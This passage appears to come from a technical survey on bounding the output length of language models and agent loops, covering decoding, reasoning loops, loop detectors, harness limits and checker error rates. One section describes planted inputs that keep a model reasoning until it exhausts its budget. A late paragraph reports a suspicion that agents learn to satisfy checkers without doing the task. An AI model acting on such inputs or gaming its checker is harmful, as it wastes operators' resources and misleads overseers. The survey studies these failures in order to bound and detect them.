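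Welleck and colleagues call a decoding method "consistent" with a model if it preserves the model's guarantee of stopping. They proved that none of these four methods is consistent with every model by constructing a small neural network in which ordinary tokens always have positive scores and the end token always has a negative one. The end token is then always the least likely, but its probability never falls below a fixed positive value. Sampling from the whole vocabulary therefore stops with probability 1, while a method that excludes even the single least likely token never stops.

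This proves only that such a model exists. To find out whether trained models behave similarly, Welleck and colleagues had several of them continue passages from Wikipedia. They counted a continuation as unfinished if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. With greedy decoding, about 12% of continuations from a simple recurrent network and about 1.5% from a more elaborate one were unfinished. Top-k and nucleus sampling left at most 0.13% unfinished, and sampling from the whole vocabulary left none. They also tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a Transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. With greedy decoding, 38% of its continuations had not ended after 500 tokens.

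### Models that are built to stop

The simplest repair is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Removing other tokens can only raise its probability, so the minimum ξ still applies and sampling stops almost surely. This requires no retraining and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But ξ may be tiny. For the simple recurrent network with a nucleus threshold of 20%, the repair reduced the share of unfinished outputs only from 0.06% to 0.04%. It also does not help greedy decoding, which can still never select the end token.

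Welleck and colleagues also designed a "self-terminating" model, in which the end token's probability rises at every step. The probability of continuing at step t is at most (1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>, where the designer chooses ε. Greedy decoding always selects the end token once its probability exceeds one half, so the output ends within about 0.69/ε tokens. For their version of GPT-2 they used ε = 0.0025, which gives a bound of 277 tokens. The share of continuations unfinished after 500 tokens fell from 38% to zero.

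The repair made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

One likely reason is that the probability of ending should not always rise. A text may well end after "The shop is open", but if it continues with "on", it should not end there. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, let the end token's probability move up and down as long as it stays above a rising minimum, 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>. The hard bound for greedy decoding is the same as before. They tested the design on GPT-2 with several values of ε:

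| Model | Hard bound with greedy decoding | Perplexity | Unfinished after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | none | 20.72 | 27% |
| ε = 0.00001 | about 69,000 tokens | 20.69 | 23% |
| ε = 0.0001 | about 6,900 tokens | 20.86 | 22% |
| ε = 0.0005 | about 1,400 tokens | 21.63 | 7% |

The smallest ε does not raise perplexity, but its hard bound is useless because it exceeds the 1,024 tokens this GPT-2 can handle. The fall in the unfinished share from 27% to 23% may also be chance, since that share varied by around 10 percentage points between training runs. Only the largest ε made a clear difference, and it raised the perplexity.

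The earlier design, in which the probability of ending can only rise, did worse than ordinary GPT-2 when ε was small. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 20%, 73% of its texts were unfinished after 1,000 tokens, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. Choi and colleagues suspect that the constraint causes this, because a model that can never lower the probability of ending has to keep it very low for most of the text.

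A token cap gives a hard bound on output length without retraining. A self-terminating model may have the advantage of learning to end its text at a sensible place before reaching the limit.

### Repetition loops in reasoning models

Looping became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models from the first half of 2025 on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens for each problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

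Several of the models were "students", trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger "teacher" model. The table gives some results at a temperature of 0, with each model's size in billions of parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Model | Size | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 32 billion | 37% |
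| OpenThinker3, trained on QwQ's reasoning | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

A student that copied QwQ perfectly would loop no more often than QwQ does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in what the students learned. The small OpenThinker3 model also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of those to the easiest third.

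These percentages only approximate the share of responses that never end, because a model can leave a loop and finish, and the test misses loops in which the wording changes each time.

### Two ways to get stuck

Pipis and colleagues suggest two ways in which learning errors produce loops. One arises when the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step backwards is easy. They studied this with a small Transformer trained on routes through a simple network of paths. Each route goes from the start to a hub, where one of five outward paths leads to the goal. At each point in the training routes, the next step leads towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

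A model that cannot distinguish the right path from the other four will divide the 0.7 equally, giving each path a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start has a higher probability, 0.3, so greedy decoding returns there every time it reaches the hub. The trained Transformer often did this. With greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, whereas picking a path at random would succeed in 20%.

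At higher temperatures, the model leaves the hub more often. For the probabilities above, its chance of taking any of the five paths is zero at a temperature of 0, about 10% at 0.2 and 70% at 1. But a higher temperature doesn't help the model pick the right path, so it wastes many steps on wrong ones.

In a variant where the training routes included some wrong paths, the Transformer's output at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the task perfectly. The Transformer reached the goal within the token limit in 72% of tests, while the perfect model nearly always did.

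Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another version of the task, each training route follows one of the five paths at random to its end and returns to the start if that path is wrong. Each path should therefore have a probability of 0.2. The Transformer's estimates were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same path on every return to the start. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of tests. At all the higher temperatures tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its outputs averaged 29.6 tokens, close to the training routes' average of 29.9.

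A higher temperature therefore restores the normal length if the learning errors are small, but not if the model has failed to learn an important step. In the AIME tests, looping largely disappeared at high temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. This suggests that some of their errors were larger.

Pipis and colleagues found responses that resemble each kind of loop. On a problem about pairs of letters, the small OpenThinker3 model kept restating how to form a pair. QwQ made substantial progress when it took over just before the final loop. On another problem, the small model reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the same mistake several times. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that their simple tasks do not capture everything that happens in real models.

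A loop tends to become harder to leave as it continues, because the model gives the repeated text a higher and higher probability. In the path-finding task, adding one endless loop per 1,000 training examples was enough to push the probability of repeating towards 1 as a loop continued. A response that is already looping is therefore less likely to end than a new one, so restarting can help. But restarting at a temperature of 0 will normally produce the same loop again.

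### Tasks that provoke loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to make models loop. They include long division to many digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The models looped on these far more often than on AIME problems. The figures below include both loops of digits and loops of whole statements.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
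|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking on | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking on | 0% | 4.7% |

The zeros are weak evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and a model that loops on 5% of such problems would loop on none of the 30 about a fifth of the time. The commercial models date from 2025, so the table does not show how often their successors loop.

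Loops of digits occurred in every kind of model and persisted even at a temperature of 1. Loops of statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. They affected 45% of responses from the 7B model in the table, but fewer than 3% from any downloadable model without reasoning training.

A larger model is not a reliable safeguard against looping. Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, whereas Pipis and colleagues, who used different problems and decoding settings, found that larger models in the same family looped less. Even within LoopBench, the looping rate fell with size for the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but stayed at around 30% for Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

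### Detecting a loop early

The harness can compare recent text with earlier text and stop the response when it finds too much repetition. This check detects a loop only after it has started, and it can also stop a correct answer, such as the decimal digits of 1/7, which repeat forever.

Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in a response by the model's internal state. They found that the model returned to the same groups, repeating its meaning in different words, before it began repeating itself word for word. Their early-warning method adds up small deviations in the internal state and raises an alarm when the total becomes large enough. The method applies only to loops of statements.

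*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that classifies a response using the model's attention, which is how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. RADAR measures how much attention goes to the prompt and whether words that appear in both the prompt and the response receive similar attention in each. It uses changes in these measurements to classify the response as answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or looping. Its score averaged 89.8% across five models, on a measure that equals the share of correct classifications when each case has exactly one label. Adjusting the attention when something seemed wrong reduced the loop rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

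An accuracy of about 90% is too low to justify stopping every response that the detector flags. Suppose 2% of responses would loop, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the others. It then flags 11.6% of all responses, and more than four in five of those would have finished normally. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that blunt limits on reasoning can discard work that a hard problem needs.

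RADAR also checks a response only when its total length, including the prompt, reaches a power of two, so a loop that starts just after the check at 8,192 tokens can't be detected until 16,384. Such a method also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model don't have. Early detection may save many tokens, but it does not set a hard bound on length.

### Inputs that prolong reasoning

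Some inputs make a model reason for much longer than the task requires. An attacker may send them directly or place them in a document that the model will read. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that keep a model looping until it has used its whole output budget. If the cap is 30,000 tokens, such an attack can make the output twenty times as long for a request that normally takes 1,500. If 5% of requests reached the cap this way and the rest stayed at 1,500 tokens, the hostile requests would account for about half of all tokens generated.

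A model's loop rate can depend heavily on the choice of input. The 7B model's rate was about nine times as high on LoopBench as on AIME 2025, even though the problems were of ordinary kinds and were not attacks tailored to the model. A loop rate measured on typical requests can therefore support a claim about ordinary use, but a claim about hostile use has to assume that any response may reach the cap.

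### What a token cap guarantees and what it costs

A token cap enforced outside the model puts a hard limit on the length of a response, though not on the time it takes to generate. This limit holds for every model, decoding method and prompt.

A response that reaches the cap may contain no answer. Reasoning models write their working first, so a response cut off at 30,000 tokens can contain only working. These failed responses also use the most tokens. If a normal response takes 5,000 tokens and 4% of responses loop until they reach the cap, the looping responses use 20% of all the tokens. If 30% of responses loop, they use 72%.

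Lowering the cap reduces this waste but also cuts off responses that would have finished. Hard problems are likely to be affected most, because they tend to need more reasoning and also caused more looping in most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested. A team can estimate the loss by running the system on representative tasks with a generous cap and counting how many correct answers arrive after each lower cap it is considering.

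The harness can also reserve part of the budget for the answer. For example, it could end the reasoning after 25,000 tokens by inserting the marker that normally closes it, and leave 5,000 tokens for a reply. The model may then give a wrong answer. It may also keep reasoning in the space meant for the reply, so the overall cap is still necessary.

Whatever the cap, the harness has to record whether each response ended with the end token or at the cap, because a truncated response can look complete. A list of five safety conditions that stops after the third may read like a list of three. Truncated commands are more dangerous. If an agent is writing a command to delete the folder "project/temporary" and the cap cuts it off after "project", running the truncated command would delete the whole project. The harness should therefore never carry out an action from a response that reached the cap.

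## Bounding an agent's loop of model calls, tools and retries

In an agent loop, the model outputs an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. A token cap ends each response, but every tool call can lead to another response. If the loop runs until the model stops calling tools, it has no hard bound, even if every model call and every tool call has one.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies in which an agent could either call a tool or return a final answer. Because the model's choice determines when the task ends, a guarantee that the agent stops has to come from the harness.

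An agent may also make the same tool call repeatedly. Seah and colleagues wrote tools by hand to replace ones that a language model had simulated in earlier tests, so that the results would be consistent. Reading an unchanged file twice through such a tool returns the same text, so an agent that keeps doing it is probably stuck. A harness can count identical calls and stop the agent at the third, for example. But this check misses an agent that changes one word of its search each time, and it wrongly stops an agent that checks every minute whether a job has finished. Like the detectors for repetition inside one response, it can save money but doesn't bound the loop.

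### How nested limits multiply

Suppose an agent may take 20 turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop. On each turn it may start a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the task and has 20 turns of its own. The harness makes up to 3 attempts at each of the sub-agent's turns, because a model call can fail or return something unusable. These limits allow 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 attempts at sub-agent turns. Run one after another at 15 seconds each, they would take 5 hours.

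Further layers of retries or sub-agents increase the number of requests the limits allow. If the software library that sends requests to the model also tries each request 3 times, the limits allow 3,600 requests. If every turn of a sub-agent can start a further sub-agent with the same limits, the lowest level alone allows at least 24,000 attempts. If sub-agents can start sub-agents to any depth, the number of attempts has no bound.

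A single counter shared by the agent and everything it starts avoids the multiplication. If the counter starts at 200, the whole group stops after at most 200 attempts, however the agents divide the work. The harness has to check and reduce the counter in one operation before each attempt. Otherwise, ten sub-agents running at once could all read the counter while one attempt is left, then make ten attempts between them.

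Retries can also make an existing time limit inadequate. The repair agent's limit of 15 seconds per step keeps its 200 steps within 3,000 seconds. If the limit applied to each attempt instead, and the harness allowed 3 attempts per step, the bound would be 9,000 seconds, more than the 55 minutes (3,300 seconds) the agent has before the fallback must start.

A limit on calls controls token use less tightly than it seems to, because harnesses often send the whole conversation with every call. If the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each round, 20 calls send 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 if every call stayed at 1,000.

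### Unbounded loops in published agents

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) surveys 70 open-source agent projects and classes 42 as plain agent loops, in which the model alone picks the next action. These projects commonly had no formal limit on attempts to recover from a failure. Wei warns that the choice of projects was subjective and that the survey has not been peer-reviewed.

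Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for unbounded loops on a much larger scale. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads an agent's source code without running it and works out which operations can lead to which others. It has to account for agent frameworks, because a framework may call a tool or hand over to another agent without any visible loop in the developer's own code. IAL-Scan then looks for paths that lead back to their start and either make costly calls or add to the conversation each time round, and checks whether a limit applies to them.

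Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories of agents written in Python. The analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74 suspected unbounded loops. Two of the researchers then checked the code by hand and confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. In 17 of the confirmed cases, the agent could retry indefinitely after an error. Another 16 involved unlimited tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns.

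One of the confirmed loops is in the open-source project bisheng, in a function that sends requests to a model from the company Moonshot:

1. The function sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads a field in the reply called the finish reason, which is "tool_calls" if the model wants to use a tool.
3. If the model has asked for a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
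4. If the finish reason is missing or is "tool_calls", the function goes back to the first step.

The loop therefore ends only when the model stops requesting tools. The code sets no limit on tool calls, rounds or time, and the conversation gets longer with every search. If the model requests an unsupported tool, the code leaves only the inner loop that goes through the requests in a single reply. The finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the function calls the model again. If the unsupported request came first in the reply, the conversation has not changed, and the model may well make the same request again.

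### A limit has to cover the whole path

The feedback path is the full sequence of operations by which one result leads to another model call. A limit on part of it may not bound the rest. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent inside a larger loop, where an evaluator can send the agent's work back. A cap of 10 turns on the agent does not bound the larger loop, because each rejection can restart the agent with 10 new turns. The number of rejections needs a limit too.

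The opposite mistake is to count only events outside the loop. Hou and colleagues found a function in NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant that, whenever the model's reply is empty, adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. A framework that counts only transitions between workflow stages would not count these retries, because they all happen within one stage. An external timer on the whole stage would cover them.

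IAL-Scan's six false alarms were all for loops with effective limits that the program had failed to trace, such as a framework's default maximum of three iterations. Such a default does bound the loop, but a safety case that relies on it has to record the framework's version, since an update could change the default.

### What 91.9% precision leaves out

IAL-Scan's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 68/74, or 91.9%. Precision does not account for loops the program missed, so a program that correctly reported one loop and missed a thousand others would have a precision of 100%.

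To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues used two other methods on the 264 projects that contained its 340 candidates: a coding agent that examined each project and a language model that read the files one at a time. Among the extra reports, they confirmed 7 more loops. IAL-Scan had therefore found 68 of the 75 known loops in those projects, or about 91%, but all three methods may have missed others. The researchers did not check the other 6,285 projects this way, so the 47 affected projects, 0.7% of the total, are a minimum.

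The language model's filtering also varies between runs. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. A report of no problems is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent has none, and a developer still has to identify the limit on each path.

"Confirmed" means that the researchers found a possible path with no effective limit, not that they watched an agent run for ever. IAL-Scan is not designed to detect agents that stay within their limits but make no progress.

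### What configuration files leave out

Many developers describe an agent in a configuration file, which lists its model, instructions, tools and limits. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, presents a formal language that turns such a file into a short program, so that software can check it for missing parts. Liu applied this check to 835 configurations from GitHub. In 483 of them, the file listed no tool that the model could call to end the loop:

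- 88 had no other stopping mechanism that the check could find.
- 95 had only a maximum number of steps.
- 300 left stopping to the framework.

Some of the 88 may not be faulty, because the program code that accompanies the file may set a limit. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of them are false alarms. But in a hand check of 50 reported errors of various kinds, 23 were false alarms because something outside the file supplied the missing setting.

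Examining 663 unprocessed configurations, Liu found six ways of stopping without such a tool. Liu treats them as equivalent, since each can end the loop, but they differ in what they guarantee:

| Mechanism | Does it guarantee a stop? |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | Yes, if every step ends |
| Maximum number of rounds between agents | Yes, if every round ends |
| End points in a workflow without cycles | Yes, if every stage ends |
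| A set phrase in the model's output | No, because the model may never produce it |
| The framework's own test for completion | Only if its code also enforces a limit |
| Ban on passing work to other agents | No, because the agent's own loop can continue |

Liu's termination theorem shows that an agent loop with a limit of n takes at most n rounds, provided that every model call and tool call ends. The guarantee therefore fails if even one tool call never ends.

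The proof also assumes that each round continues the loop at most once. An ordinary agent loop does this, but Liu's language also allows a round to continue the loop twice, as when an agent splits its task between two copies of itself and each copy does the same. A limit of 20 then allows 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 rounds, just over a million. The loop still stops, but the limit bounds the depth of the splitting instead of the total number of rounds.

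A related theorem bounds the cost by n times the price of the most expensive call, which gives $0.20 for 20 rounds at one cent per call. This assumes one call per round, but a round usually contains both a model call and a tool call. Liu's tests allow for two calls per round, which raises the limit to $0.40 if each costs a cent.

### A time bound for a fixed plan

Wei proposes replacing the open-ended loop with a fixed plan called a Graph Harness. Before any work starts, a planner, which may be a language model, lists the tasks and specifies which must finish before others can begin. The dependencies cannot form a cycle, and the plan cannot change while it runs. Each task has a time limit per attempt and a maximum number of retries.

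Let τ<sub>v</sub> be the time limit for task v and b<sub>v</sub> the number of retries, so that the task has b<sub>v</sub> + 1 attempts. The total time is then at most

Σ τ<sub>v</sub>(b<sub>v</sub> + 1) + the time limits for any waits for a person.

Four tasks with 60 seconds per attempt and 3 attempts each take at most 4 × 60 × 3 = 720 seconds. If one task also needs a person's approval, with a limit of 10 minutes, the bound becomes 1,320 seconds. Running tasks at the same time can make the plan finish sooner, or later if the tasks slow each other down enough to cause timeouts and retries, but the bound holds either way.

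The proof requires that a task stay finished once it has succeeded or failed. Each task can then use its attempts only once, and because the dependencies contain no cycle, tasks cannot all be waiting for one another. Wei states the result as termination with probability 1, but the argument gives a hard bound because it holds for any random draws the model makes.

Wei has not implemented the design, and the proof overlooks one case. If a task fails permanently, another task that requires its success can never start. Wei's permitted state transitions give the waiting task no other way to end, so it waits forever unless there is a new plan. The harness can prevent this by cancelling every task that depends on a failed one.

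The allowance for waiting needs a similar correction. The formula includes one wait for each task that needs approval, but the same list allows a task to request approval again after it has been approved and has resumed. The harness therefore has to limit the number of approval requests as well as the length of each wait.

The bound also applies to only one plan. If retries and small corrections fail, the Graph Harness can ask the planner for a new plan, which has its own tasks and attempts. Wei requires the harness to follow this order, but the order does not by itself limit the number of plans. If the planner may produce at most 3 plans, and each takes at most 720 seconds, the total is at most 2,160 seconds plus the time spent planning.

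A fixed plan suits work whose stages are known in advance. Wei recommends other designs for tasks such as investigating a service failure, where each finding determines what to do next. The repair agent is a mixed case because nobody can list its edits in advance, but its whole loop could be a single task in a larger plan, with a time limit of 3,000 seconds.

### When a later failure reopens finished work

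A late task sometimes reveals a mistake in an early one. For example, the tests may show that the design was wrong, in which case retrying the tests will not help. The sensible response is to reopen the design task, but Wei's scheme does not allow this within a plan. Reopening a finished task gives it new attempts, so it can use up its allowance more than once, and the sum of the allowances no longer bounds the total.

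Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, extend the guarantee to harnesses that allow such repairs. They show that giving each task its own repair allowance is not enough. Suppose one task makes a program faster, another reduces its memory use, and each change undoes the other. Each task may request one repair, and reopening a task restores both its attempts and its right to request a repair:

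1. The memory task finds that it cannot meet its target and reopens the speed task.
2. The speed task, with its allowance restored, cannot meet its target either and reopens the memory task.
3. The memory task has its allowance back, so it can reopen the speed task again.

The two tasks can continue like this forever because each task's allowance is restored, so its counter shows one repair left whenever it is about to request one. If each task could request only one repair in the whole run, the run would end after two repairs.

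Bhardwaj and colleagues' theorem has three conditions, of which they consider the most important to be a single repair budget, R, for the whole run. Every repair reduces this budget by one, whichever task requests it, and nothing restores it. If task v has m<sub>v</sub> attempts before any repair, the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × Σ m<sub>v</sub>.

The proof uses a lexicographic ranking, with the remaining repairs first and the remaining attempts second. Each attempt reduces the number of remaining attempts, while each repair may increase that number but reduces the number of remaining repairs. The run has at most R repairs, which divide it into at most R + 1 periods with at most Σ m<sub>v</sub> attempts in each.

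With 4 tasks, 3 attempts per task and at most R = 2 repairs, the bound is (2 + 1) × 4 × 3 = 36 attempts. If each attempt costs at most $0.50, the run costs at most $18, compared with $6 without repairs. The bound assumes that every repair restores all attempts for all four tasks, so a run that reopens only one task per repair will use fewer.

The 50 cents has to be a maximum, not an average. Each attempt may itself be an agent run of up to 20 turns, so 36 attempts could take 720 turns. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their harness enforces the spending limit during each attempt as well as between attempts. It also reserves part of the budget so that a run that reaches the limit can still write a handover.

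A single repair budget is sufficient to guarantee that the loop stops, though other rules might also work. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that no general procedure can settle a closely related question for systems that restore spent allowances. A harness that restores budgets in a complicated way may still stop, but its developers will need a separate proof that it does.

*Bounded Loops* is an unreviewed preprint by the developers of the tool it describes. It claims to prove that runs terminate and that a run cannot count as complete until a checker has passed every task. The rest of the software has only been tested. The claimed proofs do not cover how often the checkers are wrong, which the paper measures separately.

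Researchers on one project report finding six declared limits that nothing enforced, including one that was an assumption in one of their own propositions. A proof that a run makes at most 36 attempts therefore needs evidence that the software refuses the thirty-seventh. A team can test this by running tasks that always fail and request every repair they can.

### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

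A fixed limit may stop an agent that is still improving its answer or let it continue after it has stopped improving. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a stopping rule that compares successive drafts. A writer model answers a question, a critic model comments on the answer, and the writer revises it. After each revision, software converts the draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures its distance from the previous draft. Drafts with the same meaning should have a distance near zero. The loop stops when the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six rounds.

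Shrivastava proves that the loop stops within the maximum number of rounds. The proof relies only on this fixed limit, so it holds even if an adversary writes the drafts. An earlier version of the project claimed that each revision must bring the drafts closer to a single final answer. Shrivastava withdrew this claim because no known property of language models supports it, and replaced it with a conjecture that the distances do not increase on average from one round to the next.

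The evidence comes from 60 questions that require facts from more than one passage, each run for all six rounds. The distances fell by about 0.009 per round on average, but they fell at every round in only about 5% of cases. This is why the rule waits for two small changes in a row.

Shrivastava had all six drafts for every question and could therefore compare several stopping rules on the same drafts. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the average score after six rounds was 0.670.

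| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small changes in a row | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Approval by the critic | 6 | the same | 0 |
| Always after three rounds | 3 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Always after one round | 1 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| Combined rule, with scoring every round | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |

The stopping rule based on small changes saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but the scores were too variable to rule out a loss of 0.02, the largest Shrivastava was prepared to accept. Stopping after one round used even fewer tokens, and its scores did rule out a loss that large. On these questions, the more elaborate rule therefore had no advantage over a lower fixed limit, although harder tasks may benefit more from revision.

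Under the rule that required the critic's approval, the loop ran until it reached the fixed limit of six rounds. The combined rule, which also checked whether the score had stopped improving, ended the loop sooner but cost more than twice as much as six rounds without scoring. A stopping rule that calls a model can therefore reduce the number of rounds and still increase the total cost.

Drafts can also settle on a wrong answer if the writer and critic share the same misunderstanding. If the agent uses tools, its text may stay the same while it continues to send messages or make payments, so each of those actions needs its own limit. The average saving also does not reduce the worst case. The distances may never be small twice in a row, so the budget for a single run still has to cover all six rounds.

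## Whether the answer is right when the procedure stops

The limits on an agent loop guarantee that it stops, but not that its answer is right. Repeating a Monte Carlo procedure can make its errors as rare as required, but only under two conditions that language models do not usually meet. Many agents therefore retry until a checker accepts the answer. The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the checker's error rates and how hard the task is.

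### Making errors rare by repetition

Repeating other tests can reduce the chance of error, as it did with the test for composite numbers. If a test never rejects a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most one half, a false claim passes all k independent runs with probability at most 2<sup>−k</sup>.

If a procedure can err in both directions, taking a majority vote over repeated runs also reduces the chance of error. If each run is independently right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, then by Hoeffding's inequality the majority of k runs is wrong with probability at most exp(−2γ²k). For runs that are right two thirds of the time, γ is 1/6, and 249 runs bring the bound below one in a million.

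Both results require independent runs and a known bound on the error probability for the input in question, not just an average over many inputs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this point about models that check answers, since good average performance can hide systematic failures. Its guarantee limits the probability of accepting each false claim, so a model can act as the checker only if that limit holds whatever strategy the other side uses to defend the claim.

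Repeated samples from one model do not meet these conditions by default. If the prompt stays the same and the random draws are fresh, the samples are independent for that task, but nobody knows the error rate for that task. The known error rate is usually an average over tasks, and the samples are not independent relative to that average, for the same reason that restarts fail on hard tasks.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time on average. If that rate applied to every question, the majority answer from 101 samples would be wrong less than once in 10 million questions. But the model might instead be wrong 90% of the time on a fifth of the questions and 2.5% of the time on the rest. The average is still 20%, but the majority answer would be wrong on almost every question in the harder fifth.

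Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

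### Retrying until a checker accepts

Let p be the probability that an attempt is right. The checker's false-accept rate α is the probability that it passes a wrong answer, and its false-reject rate β is the probability that it fails a right one. The agent stops at the first accepted answer. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p(1 − β), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)α. Otherwise the agent tries again with the same probabilities. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

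(1 − p)α / ((1 − p)α + p(1 − β)).

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p = 0.2, and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability α = 0.05 and rejects a right one with probability β = 0.1. Each attempt then has a 0.18 probability of giving an accepted right answer and a 0.04 probability of giving an accepted wrong one. So 0.04/0.22, or 18%, of accepted answers are wrong, even though the checker catches 95% of wrong answers. On a harder task with p = 0.01, 85% of accepted answers are wrong, because wrong attempts are much more common than right ones.

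| Success rate per attempt | Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 82% | 18% | almost never |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.9% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15% | 84% | 0.2% |

A large retry budget therefore raises the completion rate partly by letting wrong answers through, especially on hard tasks. If a task is impossible, every accepted answer is wrong. An agent with a perfect checker would never finish it, but with α = 0.05 the agent returns a wrong answer within 10 attempts 40% of the time and within 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. A high completion rate on very hard tasks may indicate a weak checker.

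*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a checker that never rejects a right answer and shows that the wrong share always rises as the solver gets weaker. To keep the wrong share at 1% in the example, α would have to be about 0.2% when p = 0.2 and about 0.009% when p = 0.01.

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that reliability figures often leave out the number of attempts allowed, so two systems with the same reported checker accuracy can differ greatly in how many wrong answers they return. They also suspect, but have not yet measured, that α may rise from one attempt to the next, because an agent that learns why the checker rejected its work may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task.

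### When another attempt does more harm than good

For a single task, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same however many attempts the agent is allowed, but across a mixture of tasks it grows with the number of attempts. Suppose half of the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.01. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is 32% with one attempt per task, 40% with up to 10, and 51% with up to 100. It grows because the agent finishes most of the easier tasks early, so later attempts go mainly to the harder ones.

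Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and a much larger set of hidden tests then showed whether it was right. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, however many attempts they were allowed, the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o.

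The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the mixture above, suppose a right answer gains 1 unit and computing is free. If a wrong answer loses 1 unit, the best limit is 7 attempts. If it loses 2 units, the best limit is 1 attempt, and if it loses 3, the agent should not try at all. Stroebl and colleagues obtained similar results from their data. When a wrong program lost four times what a right one gained, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. The models are now old, and for some of them the wrong share grew only slowly, so these limits do not carry over to other systems, and each team has to work out its own from its tasks and checker.

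### Measuring a checker

These calculations need a value for α, which few developers have measured. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured it for the checkers in their own catalogue of agent tasks, which range from bookkeeping to legal documents. They took outputs that the checkers had accepted and broke them, for example by emptying a file. They counted every altered output as broken, regardless of how the checker responded. Software produced 171 of the broken outputs. Five coding agents wrote another 38 after seeing the purpose of each task but not its checker.

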